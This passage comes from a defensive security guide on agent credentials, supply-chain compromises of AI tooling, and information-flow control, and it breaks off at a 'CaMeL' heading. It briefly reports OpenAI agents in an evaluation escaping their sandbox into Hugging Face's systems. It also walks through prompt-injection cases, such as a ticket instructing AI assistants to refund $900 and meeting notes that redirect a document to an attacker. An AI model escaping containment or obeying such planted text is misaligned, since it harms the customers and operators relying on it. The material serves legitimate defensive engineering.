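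The table compares what a thief gains from a copied token in the two versions of the refund. "With its key" means the thief also copied the private key the token is bound to.

| Where the thief copies the token | Forwarded token | Exchanged token alone | Exchanged token with its key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support agent | Everything the customer may do, at every service, for up to 8 hours | Nothing | One refund task to the billing agent, for order 512, within 5 minutes |
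| Billing agent | The same | Nothing | One refund of up to $40 on order 512, within 5 minutes |
| Payments service | The same | Nothing | Doesn't arise, because the billing agent has the key |

The word "one" in the last column is correct only because step 4 checks for an earlier refund. Without that check, a thief could present C ten times in five minutes and collect $400.

Unless the shop makes tokens A and B single-use, they also remain valid after the exchange until they expire, and revoking A doesn't automatically cancel the B and C that came from it. A thief who takes A and the support agent's keys can get new copies of B for the rest of the half hour. Until the shop has replaced a component's stolen keys, it should assume that the thief controls that component.

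Narrow tokens also don't help when a service already holds a more powerful credential. An attacker who takes over the payments service doesn't need token C, because the service stores the shop's own key for its payment processor.

### How a component proves its identity

In steps 2 and 3, the authorization server needs to verify which component is requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who has a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

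The simplest way for a component to prove its identity is with a password in its configuration, but an attacker could steal that password. Workload identity removes the need for one because the platform that starts a program confirms the program's identity. In SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, software on each machine checks details of a running program, such as which container it came from and which account it runs under. It then issues the program a short-lived certificate containing its name. The billing agent can use this certificate to identify itself to the authorization server and can bind its tokens to the certificate.

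The name in the certificate has to be specific enough to tell services apart. If the support agent and the billing agent run under the same account from the same package, they may receive the same name, and the payments service couldn't accept one and reject the other. The certificate also identifies only the program, so a billing agent that has just read a hostile note receives the same certificate as one that hasn't.

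### Capabilities and attenuation

Hardy's solution was to replace names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specified rights to it. The compiler would have held one for its statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. The user couldn't have supplied one for the billing file without already having access to that file. The Texas lecture gives the file descriptor, a handle to a file that is already open, as an equivalent in ordinary operating systems.

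Token C comes close to a capability if the payments service takes the order number from the token. If the service instead takes the order number from the request and checks only that the token permits refunds, the shop has repeated Tymshare's mistake.

An agent that holds several capabilities can still use the wrong one. If the billing agent handles two customers in the same context, a malicious note in one customer's case could make it use the other customer's token. Each run therefore needs its own context and only the token for that customer. The token should stay out of the model's text, because a tool server could get the model to reveal it. The agent's ordinary code can attach the token after the model chooses a call.

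Agents have to keep some references in the model's text, such as the handles that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers issue to keep track of earlier calls. Under the protocol's guidance, a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It should store the handle with the user's verified identity and reject it if anyone else presents it. This is less simple than a pure capability, but it is sensible when the model's text also contains text from strangers.

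Capabilities become more useful if a holder can weaken one before passing it on, which security engineers call attenuation. Birgisson and colleagues introduced a practical form for web services in 2014, called macaroons. The payments service starts with a secret key and computes a tag, a short code that only someone with the key could produce. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction and compute a new tag from the old one:

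- tag 1 = HMAC(secret key, "refunds at this shop")
- tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "order 512 only")
- tag 3 = HMAC(tag 2, "at most $40")

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The billing agent receives the three phrases and tag 3. To remove the $40 limit, it would need tag 2, which it can't work out from tag 3. The payments service has the secret key, so it can check tag 3 by repeating the calculation.

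The website could restrict a macaroon this way without contacting an authorization server, so macaroons are faster than token exchange and keep working if that server is down. The disadvantage is that handovers don't go through a central service that could refuse or record them. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. The website should make the narrower copies, because if the support agent kept the original with tag 1 to make them, anyone who compromised the agent could refund every order.

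Hardy reported that systems built entirely on capabilities were usually smaller than the ones they replaced, though he worked for a company that made such a system and so had an interest in that conclusion. He also warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms can combine the disadvantages of both. The shop can't avoid a mixture, because the payment processor and the model provider issue ordinary keys, but it can remove old permissions as it introduces new ones. If the billing agent keeps its standing token after the change, an attacker can use that token and ignore tokens A, B and C.

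### Permissions that accumulate

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its work requires. This is difficult to apply to an agent because nobody knows at the start what its work will require. The MCP guidance therefore recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions, such as reading, and requesting more when a server refuses a call for lack of permission.

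This works well for the first request, but permissions then accumulate. When a client needs a new permission, the guidance is to request it along with all the earlier ones, so that the agent keeps the access it still needs. Suppose the support agent can read tickets on Monday, gains permission to edit them on Tuesday, and gains permission to export them on Thursday. If it reads a hostile page on Friday, the attacker can use all three permissions, even if that day's customer only asked about a delivery date.

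According to an article by the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision clarified these rules for long-running tasks that need more privileges as they proceed, and how a client requests refresh tokens. The added privileges and refresh tokens make long tasks practical, but they also increase what a thief can take. The shop can limit the problem by starting each conversation with only the basic permissions and discarding any extra ones when the conversation ends.

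A general-purpose client may start with more permissions than it needs, because it requests every permission a server lists if the server doesn't specify which ones a call requires. Under the guidance, the authorization server and the user at the consent screen decide which permissions to grant. An agent that works overnight may have no user present, so the authorization server's own limits matter more. A server can reduce excess requests by naming the exact permission needed when it refuses a call and by not publishing its full list of permissions.

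Narrowing an agent's token doesn't reduce the permissions of the services the agent calls. The shop's ticket server holds a database password that covers every customer, so a flaw in that server can expose all the tickets, however narrow the support agent's token is. To prevent this, the shop would need the database itself to restrict each query to one customer.

### Agent identity standards in 2026

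In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked the public how to identify and authorise agents, how to keep records of their actions that nobody can later deny, and how to prevent or limit prompt injection.

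The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of them. It now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A project to demonstrate working systems is planned. For now, companies that follow this work will find mostly well-chosen questions and fewer instructions.

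The IETF, an internet standards body, supplies most of the parts that agent protocols use. Token exchange and both binding methods are finished proposals for internet standards. Other parts are still drafts, including OAuth 2.1, whose security practices the July revision of MCP requires developers to follow. The IETF's WIMSE working group is also developing ways for programs to carry their identity between systems.

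The same revision changed how client applications identify themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the older method, in which a client registers itself automatically with each authorization server, still works but will be removed in a later version. In the newer method, a client publishes a description of itself at a web address. This shows that whoever wrote the description controls the address, but not which program on a user's computer is using it, so a malicious program on the same machine may be able to pose as a legitimate client.

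The revision also requires clients that use several authorization servers to check which server a response came from before they use the code in it. This is meant to prevent a hostile server from getting a client to send it a code or token from an honest one. The check helps only if the honest server includes its name in the response, which the revision recommends but does not require.

### Zero trust and where to check

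Many companies used to trust any request from inside their own network. Zero trust, as described in NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), grants no implicit trust based on network location or ownership. The system decides on access to each resource separately, for one session at a time, and takes into account the caller's identity and the condition of the caller's device or program.

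Zero trust would help against request forgery, the flaw that Google and others repaired in their MCP servers. If a forged request reached the payments service from inside the shop's network, the service might answer if it trusted the network, but it would refuse if it required a bound token for a specific refund, because the forged request would have none. Zero trust would not stop a properly authenticated support agent from sending a harmful task because of something it read.

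Engineers disagree about where these checks belong. One option is a single gateway that every call passes through. The shop would then have one set of rules, one log, and one place to block a compromised component. The gateway could also protect vendor software that has no checks of its own. MCP's July revision makes this approach easier because the tool's name is now in the headers.

The other option is for each service to check calls itself. This also covers calls that bypass the gateway, such as those from a program on the same machine or from someone with an old token. The payments service can also look up who placed order 512 and whether the shop has already refunded it, whereas the gateway would need a copy of that data. But five teams may write five different versions of the rules, and one team may forget to add the check.

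Suppose, for illustration, that each check has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake and the shop has five services to protect. If each service has its own check, the chance that at least one service is exposed is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but usually only one is. With a gateway alone, the chance is 5%, but a mistake there exposes all five. The average number of exposed services is 0.25 either way. If a service is exposed only when both the gateway's check and its own check fail, and their mistakes are independent, the average falls to 5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125. It would fall much less if both checks used the same faulty rule.

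NIST's model allows for both, because it separates the component that decides on access from the points that enforce the decision, so many places can apply one set of rules. For the shop, it makes sense for the gateway to check which component may call which tool, and for the payments service to check the customer, the order and the amount. If the shop can implement only one of these checks, the services that can pay out money or release customer data should check for themselves. The MCP guidance supports this to some extent, since it says that servers commonly make the mistake of treating the permissions in a token as sufficient without further checks.

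### What narrow credentials leave open

An attacker who controls a component can have it request new tokens, so they don't need to steal existing ones. Binding tokens to a key doesn't prevent this. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code inside a browser application can use the application's signing key, and that DPoP can't stop it. Such code can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can block these prepared proofs by requiring each proof to include a fresh value that the service has chosen.

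The limits on each token still reduce the damage. Suppose 60 customers an hour request refunds averaging $40, and an attacker controls the billing agent for two hours. With a separate token for each refund, the attacker can misuse at most 120 tokens, for a total of $4,800 in refunds. With the old standing token, the attacker could refund every order in the database. If the database holds 20,000 orders, also averaging $40, the possible loss is $800,000.

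Short token lifetimes also help the shop stop the attack. Once the authorization server refuses further exchanges from the billing agent, the agent's last token expires within five minutes. The shop must also prevent the attacker from restarting the agent under a new identity, and must revoke credentials in a sensible order during recovery.

A permitted action can also be wrong. Suppose the support agent requests a refund because the false page lists the kettle as recalled when it isn't. The shop loses $40 because the request passes every check: the customer did buy order 512, the refund is for $40, and the request arrives in time from the right component with the right key.

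In the earlier example with invented odds, a hostile page led to a false refund with probability 0.145. Narrow tokens don't change that probability if the attacker uses the page to argue for a refund on the order the customer selected, but they limit how much money can be lost. If the attacker could choose a $900 order, the average loss per attempt would be 0.145 × $900, or about $130. If the token only allows a refund on the $40 kettle, the average loss is 0.145 × $40, or $5.80.

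Limiting an amount doesn't prevent many harmful actions. If a token lets the support agent send only one email to one customer, that email could still be false or include another customer's address. To prevent this, the shop has to control what the model reads before it writes, or have something other than the model check what it wrote.

Some credentials can't be narrowed. The model provider may offer only a long-lived key that covers the shop's whole account, and any program that calls the provider directly must hold that key. The best the shop can do is keep the key in the model gateway, give the gateway as few other jobs as possible, set a spending limit with the provider, and replace the key regularly.

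## Shared packages, gateways and build systems

Keeping the model provider's key in a gateway protects it from a compromised agent but also gives attackers a reason to target the gateway's software. In 2026, attackers twice put credential-stealing code into releases of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway and library through which many companies send requests to different model providers. The code arrived in ordinary software updates, so neither attack needed hostile text or a mistake by a language model.

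### Why components that look separate fail together

Two components that never exchange a message may still install the same package, use the same gateway or come from the same build system. A build system, or CI/CD pipeline, is a set of machines that automatically test, package and publish software. It runs a lot of other people's code and usually also holds the credentials for publishing the result, so malicious code that runs there may be able to steal them.

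If both of the shop's agents and its gateway install the same package, that package needs its own entry on the map, with a code arrow to each of the three. From there, existing arrows lead to the memory store, the email server and the payments service, so the package has a reach of 6, more than any of the eight components. The shop's build system reaches 7, everything except the web reader, which the vendor builds. A map drawn from network traffic between the eight components would omit both the package and the build system.

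Sharing packages also weakens any safeguard that relies on two components failing separately. Suppose a large refund needs approval from two programs, one in each agent, and each program has a 1% chance a year of running malicious code from a package. If the risks are independent, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the whole risk comes from one package that both install, the chance is 1 in 100.

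A team may not know it has the package, because packages install other packages. On 24 March 2026, Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor when his machine ran out of memory, according to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026). He traced the problem to a malicious copy of LiteLLM, which the plugin had installed automatically as a dependency.

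### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The chain that ended on McMahon's machine began at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. The security company SOCRadar traces the chain to a single credential that had been replaced but not fully revoked, so it still worked.

BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how attackers used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a label that its owner can move, so projects that had pinned a tag received new code under the old name, while any that had pinned the code's hash would have kept the old code. Four days later, the same attackers' infrastructure appeared in an attack on Checkmarx's scanner KICS, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security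 Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a routine check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, explains how this exposed its publishing credentials. The build didn't pin Trivy to a version, so it took the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read credentials that a scanner doesn't need. These were long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and to the Docker registries, which distribute ready-made container images.

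The build's results would not have alerted anyone. The genuine scan still ran after the theft and produced normal output, according to an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike that Trend Micro cites.

Published accounts differ on where the theft happened. Snyk places it in GitHub's build system, but Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, a competing service. They are more likely to be right, because they are describing their own company's machines. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply* gives the same order of events but does not settle which build system was involved. The official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) reprints, also attributes the compromise to a token exposed through Trivy.

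At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. The project's source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and collected cloud keys, passwords and access tokens. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that in Kubernetes clusters the malware also tried to start a privileged container on every machine. Attackers could therefore take over a company's whole cluster because of an old credential at a scanner vendor the company had never dealt with.

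### How long the March releases were available, and who was exposed

The packages were probably on PyPI for 40 to 45 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff give a figure of about 40 minutes. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that PyPI quarantined them around 11:25 UTC, which makes it roughly 45. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that PyPI responded within approximately three hours. That could be a loose upper limit, and the other two accounts are better evidence because they agree to within minutes.

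That window is too narrow for deciding which machines to check. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. The wider window is sensible because a company's own cache can keep supplying a package after PyPI withdraws it. The same page offers scripts for searching build logs, but as written they cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so a team using them needs to extend the end time to 16:00.

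For a company that always took the newest version, the chance of installing the package during the 40-minute window depended on how often it rebuilt its software. A company that rebuilt once a day at a random time had a chance of 40 in 1,440, or about 3%, while one whose build system reinstalled everything every half hour was certain to install it in that window.

The number of affected organisations is less certain than the timing. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in March and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Another company, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 organisations. Both figures are reconstructed from stolen files and don't confirm that anyone broke into 2,500 companies, because one company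 can own several domains and a contractor's machine can hold a client's credentials.

The count of build systems is even less certain. SOCRadar gives a figure of about 434,000 CI/CD files, while eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of pipelines may have had credentials exposed. One pipeline can leave many files, so the number of pipelines could be much smaller. An organisation on such a list has good reason to replace its credentials, although the list doesn't show whether anybody used them.

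### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project replaced stored publishing passwords with PyPI's trusted publisher system, began signing its images, and limited publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office. On 21 October an attacker got a malicious version, 1.107.0, through that process.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's final account:

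1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. It held a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
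3. The attacker added jobs to the build system that collected any secrets they could read, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker proposed a change to the release process and failed to get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protection, and made the process build from a look-alike repository.
5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

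This explanation replaces an earlier theory that the tokens came from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM gateway. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator reported that theory while the investigation was still under way. According to Ankura (2026), nobody has established a link to the March attackers.

LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that same week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The owner's over-broad token seems a more serious mistake than relaxing the rule, since it would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, as Jensen and Wang point out. An agent platform that proposes code changes doesn't need to control every repository, and with a narrower token the leaked master key would have done far less damage.

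The signatures didn't help customers either, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the release and the signature was genuine. But the build record listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. Customers could have rejected the release if their software had checked that record for the exact name.

In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because its build used pinned dependencies and didn't install the malicious packages from PyPI. Pinned dependencies didn't help in October, when the official pipeline itself produced the malicious image. Four image tags pointed to it, including "latest" and "main-stable". Customers who had pinned an earlier version of the image or used the company's private enterprise registry were safe.

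The release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and it remained available through the last Docker tags until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove it. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication. LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00, over an hour later.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports tens of thousands of affected users, but the number may be lower because an automated build can download the same package many times a day. The download count is more useful for estimating how many downloads were pinned, meaning that they requested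 a specific version by number. LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week, so if the rate is even, roughly 237,000 copies were downloaded in those 104 minutes. Only about a fifth were the malicious version, so most downloads were probably pinned to an older one.

Those who did install it had little time to respond, because within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to find AI models to run at the victims' expense.

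### A package that also requests new tokens

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes a familiar design, in which the malicious code ran whenever Python started and the toolkit kept working normally. The attacker uploaded version 1.26.2 after PyPI had quarantined 1.26.1, which shows that withdrawing a bad release doesn't stop the attacker from publishing another. None of the security companies that analysed the package could explain how the attacker became able to publish them.

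The code copied stored secrets, including those in the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It also tried to request new tokens from the cloud services that certify a machine's identity, which requires no stored password. The security company StepSecurity reported that it saw these attempts but had no confirmation that any service issued a token.

If one did, replacing the stored passwords would not cancel it. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". The shop's map therefore needs a credential arrow from the build system to every service it can obtain access to, even if its disk holds no keys.

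### What a shared gateway exposes

The October malware also tried to copy the table where LiteLLM's gateway stores provider keys, though researchers at the security company Socket cautioned that the code proves only that the attackers intended to copy it.

Attackers may not need to break into a gateway to get its secrets. LiteLLM reported that a fault in its logging could, until March 2026, copy customers' credentials in readable form into spending logs and into traces collected by other monitoring tools. Anyone who could read those logs or traces could have used the credentials. The shop would therefore have to draw arrows from its monitoring system to everything those credentials give access to, even though a monitoring system normally only records activity.

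The companies that host models behind a gateway can also read the prompts. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put fake credentials into about two million prompts and sent them through AI hosting companies. Attackers used the planted Amazon keys for tens of thousands of calls, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts, removed three hosts and denied that the breach involved its own systems. A well-protected gateway wouldn't have prevented this, because the gateway has to pass the prompt to a host. The remedy is to keep working credentials out of prompts and choose the hosts explicitly.

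A shared gateway can also fail without an attacker. LiteLLM reported that in September 2026 a memory fault in its software repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways, and thousands of requests failed. But gateways also prevent outages, because they can switch to another provider when one is down. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* still recommends them for that reason, after describing the October attack. Removing the gateway would also put the provider's keys back into the agents. Most companies would do better to keep the gateway and limit what they can lose through any one of them.

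### The dispute over locally run tool servers

When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, the host application starts the server by running a command. On 15 April 2026, OX Security published an advisory claiming that this created a command-injection flaw, because Anthropic's MCP development kit runs whatever command it receives. Anthropic replied that this is expected behaviour, according to the Russian magazine Хакер.

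Anthropic's position is reasonable, since a program for starting other programs has to run commands. If only the machine's owner can choose the command, the owner gains no new power. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone with fewer rights supply the command, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

LiteLLM's gateway was one such application, because users could add tool servers to it. LiteLLM emphasised that an attacker needed a valid gateway key to exploit this, and after the fix also needed to be an administrator. But agents hold gateway keys, so in the shop, an attacker who stole the support agent's key to an unpatched gateway might have been able to run code on the machine that stores the provider's keys. The nine-arrow map has an arrow from the gateway to the support agent, and this attack adds one in the opposite direction.

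Developers still disagree about who should add the check. A restriction in the kit would protect applications whose developers never thought about the problem, but could break some that depend on unusual commands. Anthropic leaves the check to each developer, and some will miss it. Meanwhile, operators can stop agents and ordinary users from choosing launch commands, and run local servers where a hostile command can do little damage.

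### An isolation procedure

These steps apply to a company that uses such packages, and most of them apply equally to one that publishes them:

1. Pin every package, image and build tool to an exact version and hash. Install from an internal mirror, a private copy of approved packages, and wait some days before adding a new release to it.
2. Give each build job a fresh machine with only the credentials that job needs, and delete the machine afterwards.
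3. Run each tool server in a sandbox, where it can see only the files and credentials its function requires.
4. Divide the network into segments, so that each component can contact only the components it needs.
5. Set up egress control that refuses every outbound connection except those to approved addresses.
6. Give components with different privileges separate gateways, with separate provider keys.

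The table estimates how much each step would have helped a customer such as the shop. The entries are inferred from what the malware did, because nobody has tested the steps by replaying the attacks.

| Step | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft package, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pin, mirror and wait | Keeps the release out | Keeps the release out | Probably keeps it out |
| Fresh build machines | Removes the back door but doesn't undo the theft | Removes the program that fetches more code but doesn't undo the theft | Limits the theft to one job's secrets |
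| Sandboxed tool servers | Limits the theft if a tool server installed the package, as in McMahon's case | The same | The same |
| Network segments | Makes spread to other machines harder | Can keep most infected machines away from the gateway's database | Can block token requests from jobs that don't need them |
| Egress control | Blocks the upload of stolen data | Blocks the upload | Blocks the upload |
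| Separate gateways | Limits the keys lost, if the gateways upgrade at different times | The same | Little effect |

A small team that can't do all of this should probably start with pinning and egress control, which work against all three releases and don't require redesigning the system.

**Pinning and waiting.** The main drawback, as with pinned tool servers, is that old flaws stay in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM recommended pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once LiteLLM had verified one. It later disclosed an SQL injection flaw in how its gateway checks keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A team that followed the March advice and then left the pin in place may have kept running a vulnerable gateway.

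Waiting a week to install new releases also delays security fixes. LiteLLM argues that attackers can use AI agents to quickly turn a published fix into an exploit for the flaw it repairs, so the delay leaves customers exposed during the riskiest days. The company plans to give organisations some fixes privately before it publishes them. A reasonable policy is to wait a week for ordinary releases but let a named person approve an urgent fix sooner, after checking where the release was built.

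The length of the wait matters. On Snyk's dates, the malicious Trivy release was five days old when LiteLLM's build ran it, so a three-day delay would not have kept it out by itself. One day would have been enough for either LiteLLM release. Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits, because discovery no longer depends entirely on victims. McMahon found the March release by installing it, but security companies found the October one within minutes by examining new packages themselves.

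**Build machines.** Deleting a machine after each job removes anything the malware left behind, but malware can copy credentials in a moment, so separating the jobs is at least as important. After March, LiteLLM began to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. The company's *April Townhall Updates* says this is meant to stop one compromised step from inheriting broad access. If the scan had run in its own environment in March, Trivy could not have read the publishing credentials.

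The separation helped much less in October, because the attacker could change the jobs. The right to edit a build job needs as much protection as the secrets the job can read. Using fresh machines also slows everyday builds, because each machine has to download its tools again. An internal mirror recovers some of that time.

**Sandboxes.** A tool server that only searches recall notices needs none of the user's files, so running it in a sandbox causes little trouble. A server that edits a programmer's code needs access to that code and often a token to publish it. Malware in the server can take any folder or token that the operator lets into the sandbox, and people tend to add more when something doesn't work.

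Operators also have to test whether the sandbox works. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them, yet they reached a shared message board and another company's systems. After such an intrusion, the breached company has to replace every credential the intruders could have read, even if nobody has seen it used.

The map gives a first draft of the rules for network segments, since any connection it doesn't show as needed is a candidate for blocking. In the shop, for example, the email server doesn't need to contact the payments service. In Kubernetes, the rules should also cover permissions. The March malware spread by sending the cluster requests to start privileged containers, and a rule about traffic between services may not stop such a request.

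Network segments can also keep outsiders from reaching a service. If LiteLLM's agent platform had accepted connections only from the company's private network, the master key leaked in May would have been much less useful to an outsider in October. The difficulties with segments arise mostly when something breaks, because an engineer then has to work out whether a rule or a program is at fault. The quickest fix is to allow all connections, so temporary exceptions need an expiry date.

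**Egress control.** The March and October malware sent data to web addresses that resembled LiteLLM's, and the Microsoft package sent data to a public service for receiving web requests. Allowing outbound traffic only to approved addresses would have blocked all three uploads, unless someone had approved the public service for another purpose. Blocking only known bad addresses would have missed the look-alikes while they were new.

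Limiting connections to a list of approved sites doesn't stop every attack. Part of the October malware checked a file on GitHub for instructions, and few build systems can do without GitHub. An attacker could also upload stolen data to an approved site. The list is easy to keep current for the payments service, which contacts one payment processor, but an agent that browses the open web can't have a useful list. That is another reason to put browsing in a separate component with no customer data.

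**Separate gateways.** The shop could run one gateway for the support agent, which reads text from strangers, and another for the billing agent. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the support agent's gateway could not write replies to the billing agent and would get only one of the provider keys. This works only if the gateways don't share a database, an administrator key or a machine.

Two separate gateways will still fail together if both install the same malicious update on the same morning. The shop could upgrade the support agent's gateway a week before the billing agent's, but install urgent fixes on both at once. It would then have to maintain two databases and two sets of logs, and sometimes support two versions. That is a lot of work for a shop with two agents, but it is easier to justify when one agent can pay out large sums and another reads mail from strangers.

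## Keeping untrusted content from directing privileged actions

Pinned packages and separate gateways don't stop the false refund, because the hostile text arrives through connections that the shop built for reading tickets and web pages. The shop has to read what strangers write, but it can use information-flow control to keep their text from determining who gets money, even when it fools a model. Each piece of data has a label, and a program blocks an action if the labels on its inputs don't allow it.

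### Labels that follow the data

Ordinary access control restricts who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. A program with permission to read a secret file and write a public one can copy the first into the second. To address this, Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives every piece of data a security class and defines two rules. The combining rule, ⊕, gives the class of a value computed from two others. The flow rule, →, lists which classes may flow into which others. A program may store a value computed from a and b in c only if class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c).

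The classes form a lattice. Any two classes have a least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both, and data combined from the two takes that class. In one of Denning's examples, information drawn from medical and financial records may go only to places that may hold both. If every step obeys the rules, the whole sequence does too, so a program can check a long computation one step at a time.

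Denning's examples are about protecting secrets, but the same mathematics covers integrity problems such as the false refund. Untrusted data may not flow into a place that requires trusted data, while trusted data may flow anywhere. Combining the two produces untrusted data (trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of label to agents. A label can also be a list of people who may read the data or could have written it. If support staff and the customer may read a ticket, and support staff and accountants may read a payment record, then only support staff may read a summary of both. The summary's list of possible writers includes everyone on either source's list, because anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the summary.

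### A hostile ticket

Suppose a ticket about a leaking kettle also contains a paragraph telling AI assistants to refund $900 to a card number that it supplies. With labels, the shop would handle it like this:

1. The ticket server returns the ticket. The support agent's host labels it "untrusted", because strangers can write tickets.
2. The model reads the ticket together with the shop's trusted instructions and writes a summary. Nobody can reliably tell which input words influenced which output words, so the host gives the whole summary the combined label, "untrusted".
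3. The summary goes to the billing agent and into the memory store. Its label goes with it as a provenance label, a record of where data came from that stays attached when a program copies or summarises the data.
4. The billing agent's model reads the summary and produces an order for $900 to the new card. Both values inherit "untrusted". The payments service requires a trusted amount and a trusted recipient, so it refuses.

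The attack still fails, even though it has fooled two models by step 4. Rewording the attack can get it past a filter but doesn't change the label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, likewise concludes from several such systems that a text can cause harm through its influence as well as its content.

A legitimate refund takes its amount and card from the order record, which the shop's checkout wrote. But the agent looks up that record using an untrusted order number from the ticket. Under the strict rule, this makes the record untrusted too, so the shop could never refund anyone who asked by ticket.

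### An exception for two fields

The shop therefore needs a controlled exception, in which a fixed program deliberately upgrades an untrusted value to a trusted one. Security engineers call this endorsement. The billing agent accepts only a typed message from the support agent, with no free text and a fixed format for each field. The two fields are an order number and a reason from a list of eight. A program with no language model rejects any other message, checks that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, and takes the amount and card from the order record.

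A customer with three orders can then cause at most 3 × 8 = 24 different messages, which is less than 5 bits of information. That is too little to encode an instruction to pay $900 to a new card. The attacker can still cause the wrong one of the 24 messages to be sent, but the worst result is an undeserved refund of one of that customer's orders to the card that paid for it.

Developers can easily undo this protection by adding a free-text "comments" field for unusual cases. If the billing agent's model reads the comments, untrusted text can again influence its actions. Developers can send the comments to a human reviewer instead.

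### The dual-model pattern

An agent that does varied work can't use a hand-written message format for every step. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general separation that uses two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $VAR2. The privileged model sees only this name, which it can use to instruct the controller to display the output or pass it to a tool.

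Willison allowed one exception, which resembles the shop's list of reasons. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and then show it to the privileged model. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He also objected that one programming mistake that leaks text to the privileged model wastes the effort.

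The pattern also has a gap that he had not seen. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the document. The quarantined model reads the notes, follows a planted instruction, and returns the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker even though the plan was correct.

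### CaMeL

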